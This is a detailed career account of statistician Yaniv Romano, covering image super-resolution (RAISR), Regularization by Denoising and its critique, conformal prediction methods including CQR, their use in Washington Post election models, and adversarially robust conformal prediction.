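# The Career of Yaniv Romano, from Image Restoration to Conformal Prediction

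## Image restoration at the Technion and Google, to 2017

Yaniv Romano is an associate professor at the Technion – Israel Institute of Technology in Haifa, jointly appointed in electrical and computer engineering and in computer science. Until 2017 he worked mainly on image restoration, the repair of blurred, noisy or low-resolution pictures, as a student of Michael Elad at the Technion and for one summer at Google. He was then a postdoctoral researcher in statistics at Stanford, and much of his research since has been on conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn a model's single prediction into a set of possible answers with a guaranteed probability of containing the true one.

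Romano earned all three degrees in electrical engineering at the Technion: a B.Sc. in 2012, then an M.Sc. and a direct-track Ph.D. under Elad. The dates of the higher degrees are slightly uncertain. Romano's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) dates the M.Sc. to 2014 and the Ph.D. to 2017 but lists the thesis, "Topics in Visual Data Reconstruction", under 2018. Elsewhere, Romano has given 2017 for both degrees.

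### Inverse problems and denoisers

An inverse problem is the task of recovering an unknown image x from a degraded measurement y. In the standard setting y = Hx + e. Here x is a long list of pixel values, the matrix H does the damage (it blurs the image, say, or discards most of its pixels), and e is random noise. Many different images usually fit the same measurement. Upscaling by a factor of three in each direction, for instance, means finding nine pixel values for every one in hand. Fit to the data therefore cannot settle the matter, and the usual recipe is to look for the x that minimises

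‖Hx − y‖² / 2σ² + λρ(x).

The first term is the misfit to the measurement, where σ² is the noise variance. The second, ρ(x), is a penalty that should be low for plausible images and high for implausible ones, and λ balances the two terms. Finding a good ρ is the hard part, and researchers have spent decades on it.

Denoising is the simplest inverse problem, in which noise is the only damage to the image. A denoiser takes a noisy image and returns a cleaner one of the same size. By the mid-2010s, denoisers were so good that some researchers thought they were close to the best possible performance. Several of Romano's doctoral papers are about improving the results of existing denoisers, and one from 2016, with Alon Brifman and Elad, is about turning a denoiser into an upscaling method. The idea of using a denoiser for other tasks led to his best-known work in imaging.

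### RAISR

In the summer of 2015, Romano interned at Google Research in Mountain View, California, where Peyman Milanfar hosted him. The internship led to RAISR (Rapid and Accurate Image Super-Resolution), a method for upscaling photographs. Romano, Milanfar and their Google colleague John Isidoro described it in *RAISR* (2016).

RAISR first enlarges the small image with a simple method such as bilinear interpolation, which gives the right number of pixels but soft edges. It then computes a key for each small patch from the patch's local geometry and uses the key to select a sharpening filter from a table. A last step, which takes almost no computation, blends the results. To build the table, the algorithm sorts patches from example images into buckets of similar geometry and learns one filter for each bucket. The heavy computation is all done during this training, so upscaling a user's photograph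 takes roughly as much computation as the interpolation plus two or three linear filters. A patch sorted into the wrong bucket gets the wrong filter, and the paper calls the quality of the sorting crucial.

PetaPixel's *Google's RAISR Uses Machine Learning to Enhance Low-Res Photos* (2016) quoted Google's claim that RAISR matched or beat the available methods while running roughly 10 to 100 times faster, fast enough for real-time use on a phone. Google soon used it in the app for its social network Google+, which fetched a smaller version of each image and enlarged it on the user's device. Google's *Saving you bandwidth through machine learning* reported that this saved up to 75 percent of the bandwidth for each image. VentureBeat's *Google starts showing high resolution images that take up less bandwidth* quoted a Google product manager who said that the first group of Android users saved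 about a third of their total bandwidth and that RAISR was already processing more than a billion images a week. Romano also lists digital zoom on the Pixel 2 phones, the Google Clips camera and the Motion Stills video app among the products that used it. The RAISR paper won a 2021 Best Paper Award, according to the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Best Paper* list.

### Convolutional networks as sparse coding

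Part of Romano's doctorate was more theoretical and built on sparse coding, Elad's speciality, which describes a signal as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. In the convolutional version, the patterns are small and can sit anywhere in the image. Vardan Papyan, Romano and Elad stacked several such models, so that the code at one level is itself a sparse combination of patterns at the next. They observed that a convolutional neural network (the standard network for images) carries out a simple procedure for finding these codes, filtering and then setting small values to zero at each layer. This let them prove when the procedure recovers the right codes and how much error noise can cause. The proofs assume that signals fit the stacked model, and they don't show how closely real photographs do. Jeremias Sulam joined the three on follow-up papers. In 2017 Romano and Elad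 built an online course on sparse representations for edX.

### Regularization by Denoising

Romano, Elad and Milanfar (2016), in *The Little Engine that Could*, start from the claim that removing Gaussian noise from images is, to a large extent, a solved problem, and ask what else one can do with the solution. Their answer, Regularization by Denoising (RED), uses a denoiser f to define the missing penalty:

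ρ(x) = ½ xᵀ(x − f(x)).

The residual, x − f(x), is what the denoiser f would remove from the candidate image x. The penalty is half the inner product of the image with its residual. It is small if the denoiser would remove almost nothing, or if what it would remove looks unrelated to the image, as pure noise would.

To minimise anything containing this penalty one needs its gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest. That looks like bad news, because f may be a long and messy program that nobody wants to differentiate. The paper's surprising claim is that no such work is necessary, because the gradient is just the residual, x − f(x). The claim rests on two conditions:

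- **Local homogeneity:** making the input slightly brighter or darker scales the output by the same factor, so f(cx) = c·f(x) for c close to 1.
- **Strong passivity:** the Jacobian of the denoiser has no eigenvalue larger than 1 in size. The Jacobian is the table of numbers that tells how much each output pixel changes when each input pixel changes. The authors read the condition as a ban on magnifying the image.

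Differentiating the penalty produces x, minus half of f(x), minus half of a term in which the Jacobian multiplies x. Homogeneity implies that the Jacobian times x equals f(x), so the two halves add up and x − f(x) remains. The simplest algorithm, steepest descent, then repeats

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − μ [ Hᵀ(Hxₖ − y)/σ² + λ(xₖ − f(xₖ)) ],

where μ is the step size. Each round moves the image a little towards agreement with the measurement and a little towards its own denoised version, at the cost of one call to the denoiser. The authors also argued that passivity makes the penalty convex (bowl-shaped, with no false bottoms), in which case the algorithm must reach the best possible value of the objective.

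RED had a rival in Plug-and-Play Priors, which Venkatakrishnan, Bouman and Wohlberg had proposed a few years earlier. Plug-and-Play uses ADMM, a standard optimisation procedure that alternates between fitting the data and solving a problem that has the form of denoising. It runs an off-the-shelf denoiser at the second step. This works well, but an arbitrary denoiser may not correspond to any penalty, so it is unclear what the procedure is minimising. The user also has to choose how quickly one of the parameters grows from round to round. Romano and colleagues offered RED as an alternative with an explicit objective, a free choice of optimisation procedure and fixed parameters.

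They ran both with the same denoiser, a trained network called TNRD, and compared them with NCSR, a specialised restoration method. The tests used ten standard images for deblurring and nine for upscaling, all artificially degraded. Scores are average peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels, a logarithmic measure of closeness to the original image, and higher is better.

| Task | RED | Plug-and-Play | NCSR |
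|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform blur | 30.40 | 30.38 | 30.36 |
| Gaussian blur | 31.17 | 31.33 | 31.09 |
| Threefold upscaling | 28.65 | 28.63 | 28.48 |

The differences are tiny. A gap of 0.02 dB is about half a percent in squared error, and the RED column takes the best of three variants in each row. Romano and his coauthors also tuned every method by hand on the test images. They concluded that RED equals Plug-and-Play in deblurring quality, and the table supports no stronger claim. Still, RED kept up with a specialised method, which is notable for a general recipe whose denoiser nobody had retrained for the purpose. Even with a crude median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, RED beat plain bicubic enlargement by 2.19 dB in upscaling.

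RED was more stable than Plug-and-Play, which did not converge with TNRD. In the upscaling test, Plug-and-Play's quality began to fall after about 200 rounds, so Romano and his coauthors stopped it at the point that gave the best average score. A user without the original image could not do this. Plug-and-Play's final result also depended on its parameters. The RED variants settled at nearly the same quality, and changing the corresponding parameter in the ADMM variant affected only the speed. RED's results did depend on the noise level that the denoiser assumes, and the paper left open how to choose it.

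### The objection to RED

Reehorst and Schniter (2018), in *Regularization by Denoising*, admired the algorithms and rejected the explanation. Working the derivative out entry by entry, they found that the true gradient of the penalty is

x − ½ f(x) − ½ [Jf(x)]ᵀx,

where Jf(x) is the Jacobian and the raised T means that its rows and columns have changed places. Homogeneity says something about the Jacobian times x. It says nothing about the transposed Jacobian times x. The two agree for certain only if the Jacobian is symmetric, that is, if a nudge to pixel A changes output pixel B exactly as much as a nudge to B changes output A. RED's two conditions do not include symmetry.

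A two-pixel image is enough to show the problem. Suppose x = (10, 2) and the denoiser multiplies x by a fixed matrix with rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), so that each output pixel includes a quarter of the other pixel's value. The output is (8, 4), and the residual and the true gradient are both (2, −2). If the bottom row is instead (0, 1), the left output pixel still depends on the right input pixel, but the right output pixel no longer depends on the left. The output is then (8, 2) and the residual is (2, 0), while the true gradient is (2.25, −1.25). The penalty term in RED's update would leave the right pixel unchanged, although raising it from 2 to 3 would lower the penalty from 10 to 8.75. Both matrices satisfy homogeneity and passivity, but with the second the penalty is not convex, so the guarantee of a global optimum no longer holds.

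Reehorst and Schniter proved that when the Jacobian of f is asymmetric, no penalty has x − f(x) as its gradient, so choosing another penalty cannot fix the explanation. The Jacobian of a smooth function's gradient is always symmetric because the order of second derivatives does not matter.

To see how much this matters in practice, they measured six real denoisers on small patches from 17 standard test images. Both scores in the table are relative squared errors. The asymmetry score is zero when the Jacobian is symmetric. The gradient score is zero when RED's rule is exact, and guessing that the gradient is zero everywhere would score 1.

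| Denoiser | Asymmetry of Jacobian | Error of RED's gradient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelet thresholding | 5 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.381 |
| Median filter | 1.50 | 0.904 |
| Non-local means | 0.250 | 0.829 |
| BM3D | 1.22 | 0.790 |
| TNRD | 0.0378 | 0.416 |
| DnCNN | 0.0172 | 1.76 |

Non-local means and BM3D use similar patches within an image, while TNRD and DnCNN are neural networks. The corrected formula had an error below 10⁻¹² for all four. For DnCNN, RED's rule had a larger error than an estimate of zero would have had.

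Asymmetry is only part of the problem. The wavelet denoiser in the table is symmetric, but the gradient rule still fails for it because local homogeneity holds only approximately. The 2016 paper had tested homogeneity by comparing outputs for slightly rescaled images and found near-perfect agreement, a result that Reehorst and Schniter reproduced. But the gradient rule uses a derivative, which divides the small mismatch by the small rescaling, so the mismatch is no longer negligible. The denoisers in these measurements assumed a noise level of 25, against 3 to about 4 in RED's TNRD experiments, so the errors may differ in size there, although the proof does not depend on their size.

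In a run with the median filter, the steepest-descent algorithm approached a point where its update was zero, but the objective did not decrease. So the algorithms work, but with common denoisers they do not minimise the stated objective. This weakens one of the main advantages claimed for RED over Plug-and-Play, its clear objective function. The experimental results still hold, including the easier tuning.

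Reehorst and Schniter proposed an explanation for why RED algorithms still work, which they called score matching by denoising. The "score" of an image is the direction in which the logarithm of its probability rises fastest, towards more plausible images. According to Tweedie's formula, an old result, if a denoiser f has the smallest possible average squared error, then f(x) − x equals the noise variance times the score of a slightly blurred version of the distribution of images. A practical denoiser approximates that ideal one, so its residual, x − f(x), approximates the negative score times the noise variance. On this view, each RED step moves towards more probable images, and the denoiser doesn't need a symmetric Jacobian, because it only has to be close to the ideal denoiser and need not be the gradient of any function. The explanation also suggests setting λ to one over the noise variance.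 It doesn't guarantee that the steps converge, but Reehorst and Schniter separately proved convergence for a modified RED algorithm, assuming that the denoiser never pushes two images further apart.

The dispute seems to have been friendly. At the 2018 SIAM imaging conference in Bologna, Romano, Milanfar and Elad organised a session that included *Fast Algorithms for Regularization-by-Denoising*, a talk by Schniter, Rizwan and colleagues. Elad and Milanfar also came to accept the criticism of RED's theory. In *Regularization by Denoising via Fixed-Point Projection (RED-PRO)*, Cohen, Elad and Milanfar called the justification of both RED and Plug-and-Play incomplete and recast RED as a convex problem. In *Denoising*, Milanfar and Delbracio (2025) state the gradient rule only for locally homogeneous denoisers with a symmetric Jacobian, and concede that most practical denoisers do not meet their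 definition of an ideal denoiser.

In the same survey, Milanfar and Delbracio describe diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, as a rapidly emerging tool for inverse problems. In *A note on the convergence of RED algorithms under minimal hypotheses*, Traonmilin and Aujol (2026) proved that a modified version of RED converges, but left open whether the original algorithm converges under comparably weak assumptions.

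In 2020 the imaging-science group of SIAM, the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics, gave Romano its early career prize. His prize lecture was on RED. By then he had worked in Stanford's statistics department for two years.

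## Postdoctoral research at Stanford, 2018 to 2020

At Stanford, Romano worked under Emmanuel Candès, a professor of mathematics and statistics. Four fellowships helped fund his stay. The Zuckerman fellowship, which Romano says goes to five people a year, ran from 2018 to 2020, as did fellowships from the ISEF Foundation and the Technion's Viterbi programme. A Koret fellowship at Stanford covered 2019 and 2020.

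His coauthors in these years included Matteo Sesia and Evan Patterson of the statistics department, Chiara Sabatti, who worked in both statistics and biomedical data science at Stanford, and Rina Foygel Barber of the University of Chicago. With Stephen Bates and Candès he wrote a 2020 paper on equalized odds, a fairness rule under which predictions may not depend on group among people with the same true outcome.

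### Knockoffs

Romano's first statistical project was about selecting the variables relevant to an outcome from a long list, such as the mutations that make a virus resistant to a drug. The knockoff method, which Barber and Candès had introduced, gives every variable a fake copy. The copies imitate the statistical relations among the originals, but the researcher makes them without looking at the outcome. An irrelevant variable is then as likely to score below its copy as above it on a measure of importance, so the number of copies that score higher than their originals helps estimate how many originals scored higher by chance. Researchers can use this estimate to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of irrelevant variables among those selected.

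Valid copies are hard to make without knowing how the variables are distributed. In *Deep Knockoffs*, Romano, Sesia and Candès (2018) trained a neural network to make them from data alone. In simulations with heavy-tailed variables, the network's copies kept false discoveries under control, while those from an older method that matched only averages and correlations did not. The network also led to more discoveries than older methods in real data on 150 mutations in 1,431 HIV samples. Many of those mutations were already known to matter. Romano and his coauthors were unsure whether the data met the method's assumptions and offered the analysis only as an illustration.

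### Conformal prediction

Most of Romano's other Stanford papers are about conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues had developed since the late 1990s. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, starts by dividing the data at random into a training set and a calibration set. One trains a model on the first set, lets it predict every example in the second, and records the size of each error. These are the error scores. Suppose there are n of them, and α is the share of misses one is willing to accept. One sorts the scores and picks the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it q. For a new case with features X, the prediction interval C(X) runs from q below the model's prediction to q above it, and the true answer Y satisfies

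P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof is short. With nine calibration examples and α = 0.2, q is the eighth smallest score. The new example's score is unknown, but it brings the total to ten. If the ten examples are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from smallest to largest. It therefore has an 80 percent chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case it is no larger than q and the interval contains the true value. If no two scores are equal, coverage also cannot exceed 1 − α by more than 1/(n+1), so with 1,000 calibration examples a 90 percent interval contains the true value between 90 and 90.1 percent of the time.

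The argument holds even if the model is bad or the data don't follow a bell curve. A bad model makes large errors on the calibration data, which makes its intervals wide. But the calibration examples must stay out of training, because models tend to make smaller errors on examples they were trained on, which would make q too small. Coverage of 95 percent requires at least 19 calibration examples. With fewer, the score the formula requires would rank beyond the largest one available, and only an infinitely wide interval would guarantee that coverage. The probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases, so an unlucky calibration set can leave coverage below the target.

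### Conformalized quantile regression

Split conformal intervals all have the same width, 2q, which is wasteful if some cases are much harder to predict than others. A forecast of doctor visits, for example, would have the same margin of error for a healthy student and a chronically ill pensioner.

Quantile regression, which Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett published in 1978, produces intervals of varying width. For a given X, it estimates a value that a chosen share of outcomes should fall below, rather than the average outcome. To estimate the 95 percent quantile, the training procedure applies a penalty of 0.95 for each unit by which the estimate is too low and 0.05 for each unit by which it is too high. Because the penalty for a low estimate is 19 times as large, the total penalty is smallest when only 5 percent of outcomes exceed the estimate. In theory, the 5 and 95 percent quantiles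 form a 90 percent interval, but with finite data there is no general guarantee of that coverage. In one earlier study of neural networks, the coverage of nominal 95 percent intervals fell well below 50 percent under some training settings.

Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, combined the two methods. Their procedure, CQR, works as follows:

1. Fit a lower and an upper quantile on the training data. This gives every case a raw interval.
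2. Score each calibration example by max(lower − Y, Y − upper). If Y lies outside the raw interval, the score is the distance by which the interval missed. If Y lies inside, the score is zero or negative, and its size is the distance to the nearer end.
3. Take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score, as before.
4. For a new case, subtract this number from the lower end of the raw interval and add it to the upper end.

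Suppose again that n = 9 and α = 0.2, and that the scores are −4, −3, −2, −1, 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5. Only four of the nine are negative, so the raw intervals contained fewer than half of the calibration answers when they should have contained about 80 percent. The eighth smallest score is 3, so a raw interval of 40 to 60 becomes 37 to 63, and one of 10 to 14 becomes 7 to 17. If the eighth smallest score had been −2, the raw intervals would have been too wide, and 40 to 60 would have shrunk to 42 to 58. The guarantee follows from the same ranking argument, which holds for any score computed the same way for calibration and new cases.

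Romano and colleagues tested ten methods on 11 standard datasets, including medical spending surveys, bike rentals, concrete strength and comments on Facebook posts. They split each dataset at random 20 times, with 80 percent for training and calibration and 20 percent for testing, which came to 2,200 runs. They aimed for 90 percent coverage. They divided the outcomes in each dataset by their average size, so an interval of length 1.4 is 1.4 times the average size of an outcome. The table gives the averages for the two kinds of model that they combined with every approach.

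| Approach | Length, neural network | Coverage | Length, random forest | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 2.16 | 89.92% | 2.24 | 89.99% |
| Locally adaptive conformal | 1.81 | 89.95% | 1.82 | 89.95% |
| Quantile regression alone | 1.49 | 88.51% | 2.23 | 92.62% |
| CQR | 1.40 | 90.05% | 1.41 | 90.33% |

CQR's intervals were about 35 percent shorter than those of split conformal prediction and 23 percent shorter than those of the locally adaptive method, its closest conformal alternative. CQR beat both on 10 of the 11 datasets. The locally adaptive method trains a second model to predict the size of the first one's errors, and scales the interval to match. But the second model learns from errors on the training data, which are smaller than errors on new data, especially for neural networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. The comparison with plain quantile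 forests is less fair, because Romano and his coauthors tuned the quantile levels for CQR but left them at 5 and 95 percent for the plain version.

In *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* (2019), Sesia and Candès tested CQR against another new method that combines conformal prediction with quantile regression, and found that CQR usually gave tighter intervals. This is useful evidence, but it isn't independent, because Candès co-authored CQR.

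*Conformalized Quantile Regression* (CQR, 2019) appeared at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. One referee objected that conformal prediction was already valid for any regression algorithm and any score, so CQR was a direct application of it with "exactly the same" proofs. The referee also pointed out that CQR still adds the same constant to every interval. The meta-reviewer largely agreed with the first point, but replied that varying spread had remained a problem for conformal prediction for 20 years and that working out the solution in detail was a good contribution. That seems fair. The guarantee was Vovk's and CQR added shorter intervals, so the case for it rests mostly on the experiments.

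### The limits of average coverage

The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over the whole population. Suppose that nine people in ten belong to a group whose intervals always contain the truth, and the rest belong to a group whose intervals never do. Coverage is then 90 percent, so the guarantee holds even though nobody in the second group is covered. Conditional coverage, which means 90 percent coverage for every possible X, would be better. But Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) explain in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* that this is generally impossible with finite data unless one makes strong assumptions or accepts uselessly large sets.

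CQR partly addresses this, since its intervals tend to widen where the outcome is uncertain. *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2020) did something similar for problems where the answer is a label, such as the digit in an image. A common approach was to include every label whose estimated probability exceeds a fixed cutoff, but using the same cutoff for all images can leave the hard ones with too little coverage.

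The 2020 method instead adds labels to the set, most likely first, until their total estimated probability reaches a threshold. If three labels have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a threshold of 0.9 gives a set of two. With perfect probabilities, 0.9 would be the right threshold for 90 percent coverage. Since real models are often overconfident, the method sets the threshold by calibration. The score of a calibration example is roughly the total probability of the labels added up to and including its true label, and the quantile step is the same as before. The method also uses some randomness to avoid exceeding the target coverage. At a target of 50 percent, it leaves out the most likely label in the example one time in six, because that label alone has a probability of 0.6.

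To check conditional coverage, Romano and his coauthors searched for the slice of the data with the worst coverage, among slices holding at least a tenth of the cases. On a standard set of handwritten digits, all methods reached 90 percent coverage on average. In the worst slice, only the new methods did, and only with a neural network or a support vector machine. With random forests, every method fell short there, probably because the forests estimated the probabilities badly. The improvement in conditional coverage therefore depends on the quality of the model, while the marginal guarantee does not. Zhou and colleagues, who include Sesia, still used this score in their 2026 experiments.

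The paper also has a version for small datasets, which uses cross-validation so that every example serves for both training and calibration. Its coverage typically reached 90 percent in the experiments, but the proof guarantees only about 80 percent. Romano and colleagues warned that all of these sets may lose their coverage when exchangeability fails, as it can with time series. Romano later worked on this problem at the Technion.

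In *With Malice Towards None*, Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019) addressed the two-group problem by calibrating separately within each group, which requires knowing the groups in advance. The ranking argument then guarantees 90 percent coverage for every group, a property they called equalized coverage. The model can still learn from everyone's data, which helps when one group is small.

They tried it on a US survey of 15,656 people, predicting how much each person used medical services. The table shows averages over 40 random splits of the data, using a neural network trained on both groups together.

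| Method | Coverage, non-white | Coverage, white | Length, non-white | Length, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 92.0% | 87.1% | 2.91 | 2.91 |
| Split conformal, calibrated by group | 90.4% | 90.2% | 2.74 | 3.15 |
| CQR | 90.5% | 89.4% | 2.53 | 3.08 |
| CQR, calibrated by group | 90.2% | 90.1% | 2.53 | 3.10 |

Plain CQR had already closed most of the gap between the groups, though without a guarantee, by giving wider intervals to the white group, whose use of services was harder to predict. Romano and his coauthors defended these unequal widths, which might themselves seem unfair, by arguing that a decision maker should see when predictions are worse for one group, and may then collect more data or look for better features.

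The method also requires each person's group membership, which the law sometimes forbids decision makers to use. Romano and colleagues argued that ignoring this information can do harm too. For example, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a risk score that leaves out sex can overstate the danger women pose.

*Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) proposes a reasonable alternative to equalized coverage: equal coverage across groups among people who have the same outcome. Under equalized coverage, two groups could each have 90 percent coverage overall while heavy users of medical care in one group have much lower coverage than those in the other. According to the paper, the two standards are generally incompatible.

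### The Washington Post's election models

CQR had its first real-world application in the 2020 US presidential election, according to Stanford News' *Stanford statisticians and Washington Post data scientists build more honest prediction models*. The Washington Post used it on election night to estimate each candidate's uncounted votes. Axios' *The Washington Post won't predict the election outcome* (2020) quoted Jeremy Bowers, the newspaper's director of engineering, as saying that the tool was "not designed to call races".

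Romano contributed the method, which he had published with Patterson and Candès the year before. Lenny Bronner, a data scientist at The Washington Post, developed the election model with help from John Cherian, a doctoral student in statistics at Stanford. The newspaper's *2020-election-night-model* (2020) also credits the election-data company Decision Desk HQ/0ptimus.

*Predicting Elections using Live Data at The Washington Post* (Bronner, Johri and Bowers, 2020) describes the newspaper's first live model, which forecast turnout in Virginia's 2019 state elections. The model did not use CQR and assumed that errors follow a normal distribution. Its intervals were meant to have 95 percent coverage, but with three quarters of precincts reporting, coverage was 86 percent for the House of Delegates and 81 percent for the state Senate. Bronner, Johri and Bowers suspected that the order of reporting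 contributed to the shortfall, because rural precincts tend to report first and turnout was probably high in the cities, which reported late.

CQR removes the need to assume a normal distribution, but it does not correct for the order in which counties report on election night. The counties that have finished counting serve as the labelled data, and the rest are the new cases. The early counties are usually small places where more people vote in person, so the two sets are not exchangeable and the guarantee does not apply.

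Bronner and Cherian therefore had to add an assumption. They compared each county's result with its result in 2016 and assumed that similar counties would change in similar ways. If turnout rose in the suburbs that had finished counting, the model predicted a rise in comparable suburbs that had not. This is much weaker than assuming that early counties are typical of the country, but it can still be wrong. If late counties had moved differently from early ones with the same demographics, the intervals could have missed far more often than their stated error rate. The team tested the model on every presidential election since 1992 and, Stanford News reports, found that its predictions closely matched the results. The Washington Post's later software, *elex-live-model*, can run a similar check during the count. It calculates how far off a forecast of an earlier election would have been if it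 had used only that election's results from the counties that have reported so far in the current one.

Another difficulty was that readers care more about states than counties. CQR gives an interval for one county at a time, and one cannot simply add the intervals up because the errors of different counties are related. Cherian, Bronner and Candès say in *Election modeling in 2024* that the earlier model combined the counties with a Gaussian model in which all errors were equally correlated. The newspaper's state intervals therefore still depended on a normal distribution.

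The newspaper showed the outstanding votes as a colour gradient, darkest at the most likely totals. It left out the average forecast because Bronner had learned from researchers that people who see an average tend to ignore the uncertainty around it. On election night, the error bars for Joe Biden were short on the low side and long on the high side. Results from suburban counties that had finished counting suggested he could do much better than the Democrats had in 2016 and was very unlikely to do worse. For several days the model strongly predicted that Biden would win Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania, which he did. Bronner called the wait "very, very stressful". Three correct predictions in one election are weak evidence about coverage, since similar states tend to swing together.

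Cherian and colleagues called the model unstable and replaced much of it for 2024. The new version predicts each county's margin and change in turnout, and extrapolates from partial counts. It uses a newer conformal method, by Isaac Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, that guarantees coverage within chosen groups of counties. It refits the model on many resampled versions of the data to turn county predictions into a 90 percent interval for a whole state. Romano describes the 2024 model as an enhancement of CQR, but he was not a co-author of the extension. The new version also depends on an assumption, that the errors remaining after the model is fitted to the complete results are independent from county to county. A late swing across a whole region would violate this assumption if the model's features did not capture the swing.

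## Building a research group at the Technion, 2021 to 2023

Romano returned to the Technion in January 2021 as an assistant professor, with a joint appointment in two faculties. The post belongs to a computer engineering centre that the two faculties share, according to Technion's *Welcome! New academic staff at the faculty* (2021). Within the year he won an Alon Fellowship from Israel's Council for Higher Education and a researcher-recruitment prize from the Prime Minister's programme for smart mobility and alternative fuels. Technion's *The Prime Minister's Award For Innovation In Transportation* (2021) lists image processing, artificial intelligence and big data among the prize's fields.

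The Israel Science Foundation gave him 200,000 shekels a year from 2021 to 2025 for a project on predictions with valid confidence. He also received two smaller awards with no conditions attached, $50,000 from Citi starting in 2021 and $43,500 from Verily Life Sciences starting in 2022. Romano designed a graduate course, "Reliability in Machine Learning", which he has taught in both departments since 2021. He has consulted on quantum machine learning for LightSolver, a company in Tel Aviv, since 2022.

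His first students were soon writing papers. Shai Feldman worked with Romano and Stephen Bates on improving conditional coverage, while Shalev Shaer studied how to test whether a variable matters while the data are still coming in. Asaf Gendler studied attacks on conformal prediction, and Bat-Sheva Einbinder studied wrong labels. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2023), including Romano, also used calibration to detect outliers, by comparing a new case's score with those of ordinary cases. Meshi Bashari then worked on making such tests less dependent on chance. Margaux Zaffran, a doctoral student from France, visited the group for a few months in 2022, which led to a paper on prediction sets for cases with some inputs missing.

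### Error bars for every pixel

In 2022 Romano returned to inverse problems, this time asking how far one can trust a restored image. A neural network that sharpens a poor scan may also invent details that can look as convincing as the real ones. In *Image-to-Image Regression with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification and Applications in Imaging*, Angelopoulos, Kohli and colleagues (2022) gave every pixel its own interval. Most of the team, which included Bates, Michael Jordan and Jitendra Malik, worked at Berkeley.

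The network learns to produce the restored image f and two rough estimates for each pixel: l, how far the true value might lie below f, and u, how far it might lie above. These estimates can be badly wrong, so calibration corrects them by multiplying them all by a single number λ. Each pixel's interval then runs from f − λl to f + λu.

To choose λ, the method computes the average share of pixels that fall outside their intervals in n calibration images whose true versions are known. It then adds a safety margin of √(ln(1/δ)/2n) and picks the smallest λ for which the total is at most α. The expected share of missed pixels in a new image is then at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration images, where δ allows for an unlucky calibration set.

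The team set α and δ to 0.1. With 3,474 calibration images, the margin is 0.018, so at most 8.2 percent of calibration pixels may fall outside their intervals. With 100 images, the margin is 0.107, which is larger than α. The team therefore used tighter margins in its experiments than this simple formula gives.

| Task | Input | Target | Training images | Calibration images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
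| Microscopy of white blood cells | Two images lit from opposite angles | Map of how much the cell delays light | 1,800 | 100 |
| Knee MRI | Scan with a quarter of the measurements | Full scan | 27,993 | 3,474 |
| Electron microscopy of a fruit fly's brain | Image with a quarter of the resolution in each direction | Original image | About 2 million | About 25,000 |

The share of missed pixels stayed within the set limit in all three tasks. In the first two, the team compared four ways of estimating l and u, and quantile regression gave the narrowest intervals. They used only quantile regression on the fly brain images because that dataset takes up 26 terabytes. One restored knee image contained a detail absent from the full scan, and the intervals there were wide. In the fly brain images, the intervals periodically shrank to zero length, correctly, because the input already contained those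 pixels unchanged.

But the guarantee limits only how many pixels the intervals miss, and the missed pixels may be the ones that matter most. A knee slice has 320 × 320 pixels, so a 10 percent allowance is enough to miss a square of about 101 × 101, which could contain an entire small injury. Angelopoulos and his coauthors recognised this problem and checked whether pixels with wide and narrow intervals had similar error rates. Quantile regression came closest to equal rates in the MRI and cell experiments, and the rates were roughly even for the fly brain. These experimental results are reassuring, but they are not part of the guarantee.

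### Deliberately altered inputs

A change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel a photograph. Such an attack also breaks exchangeability, because the attacker alters the new image but not the calibration images. In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) measured the effect on three standard image datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which have 10, 100 and 1,000 classes. With a target of 90 percent, ordinary conformal prediction covered the true label only 27, 29 and 38 percent of the time on the attacked images.

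Their solution assumes a known limit ε on the size of the attack, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes to the pixel values. If no attack within this limit can raise a label's error score by more than M, adding M to the threshold keeps coverage at 90 percent or more, because any true label that would have passed the old threshold before the attack will pass the new one after it.

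For a deep network, M is generally unknown. Gendler and colleagues therefore replaced the original score S, which lies between 0 and 1, with a smoothed score:

S̃(x, y) = Φ⁻¹(average of S(x + v, y) over random noise v).

Here x is the image, y is a candidate label and v is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. An attack shifts the cloud of noisy copies a little, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily and their average scores cannot differ much. By a known theorem, the attack can raise S̃ by at most ε/σ, which is the M that the method requires.

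In the main experiments, σ was twice ε, so the threshold rose by 0.5. On the original scale, an attack could therefore raise an average score of 0.5 to at most 0.69. A larger σ would require a smaller increase, but the extra noise makes the images harder to classify.

With the raised threshold, coverage was slightly above 90 percent on all three datasets. Most of the improvement came from smoothing, which reached 87 to 88 percent even with the ordinary threshold, partly because the classifiers had learned from images with added noise. That training also made them somewhat less accurate. The sets were larger than ordinary ones, and the guarantee does not apply to attacks that exceed the assumed limit.

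A more serious problem was that the theorem concerns the exact average over all possible noise, which nobody can compute for a deep network. The algorithm estimates this average from 256 noisy copies, or 64 for ImageNet. Gendler and colleagues left a bound on the resulting error to future work, but still presented the method as having a rigorous guarantee.

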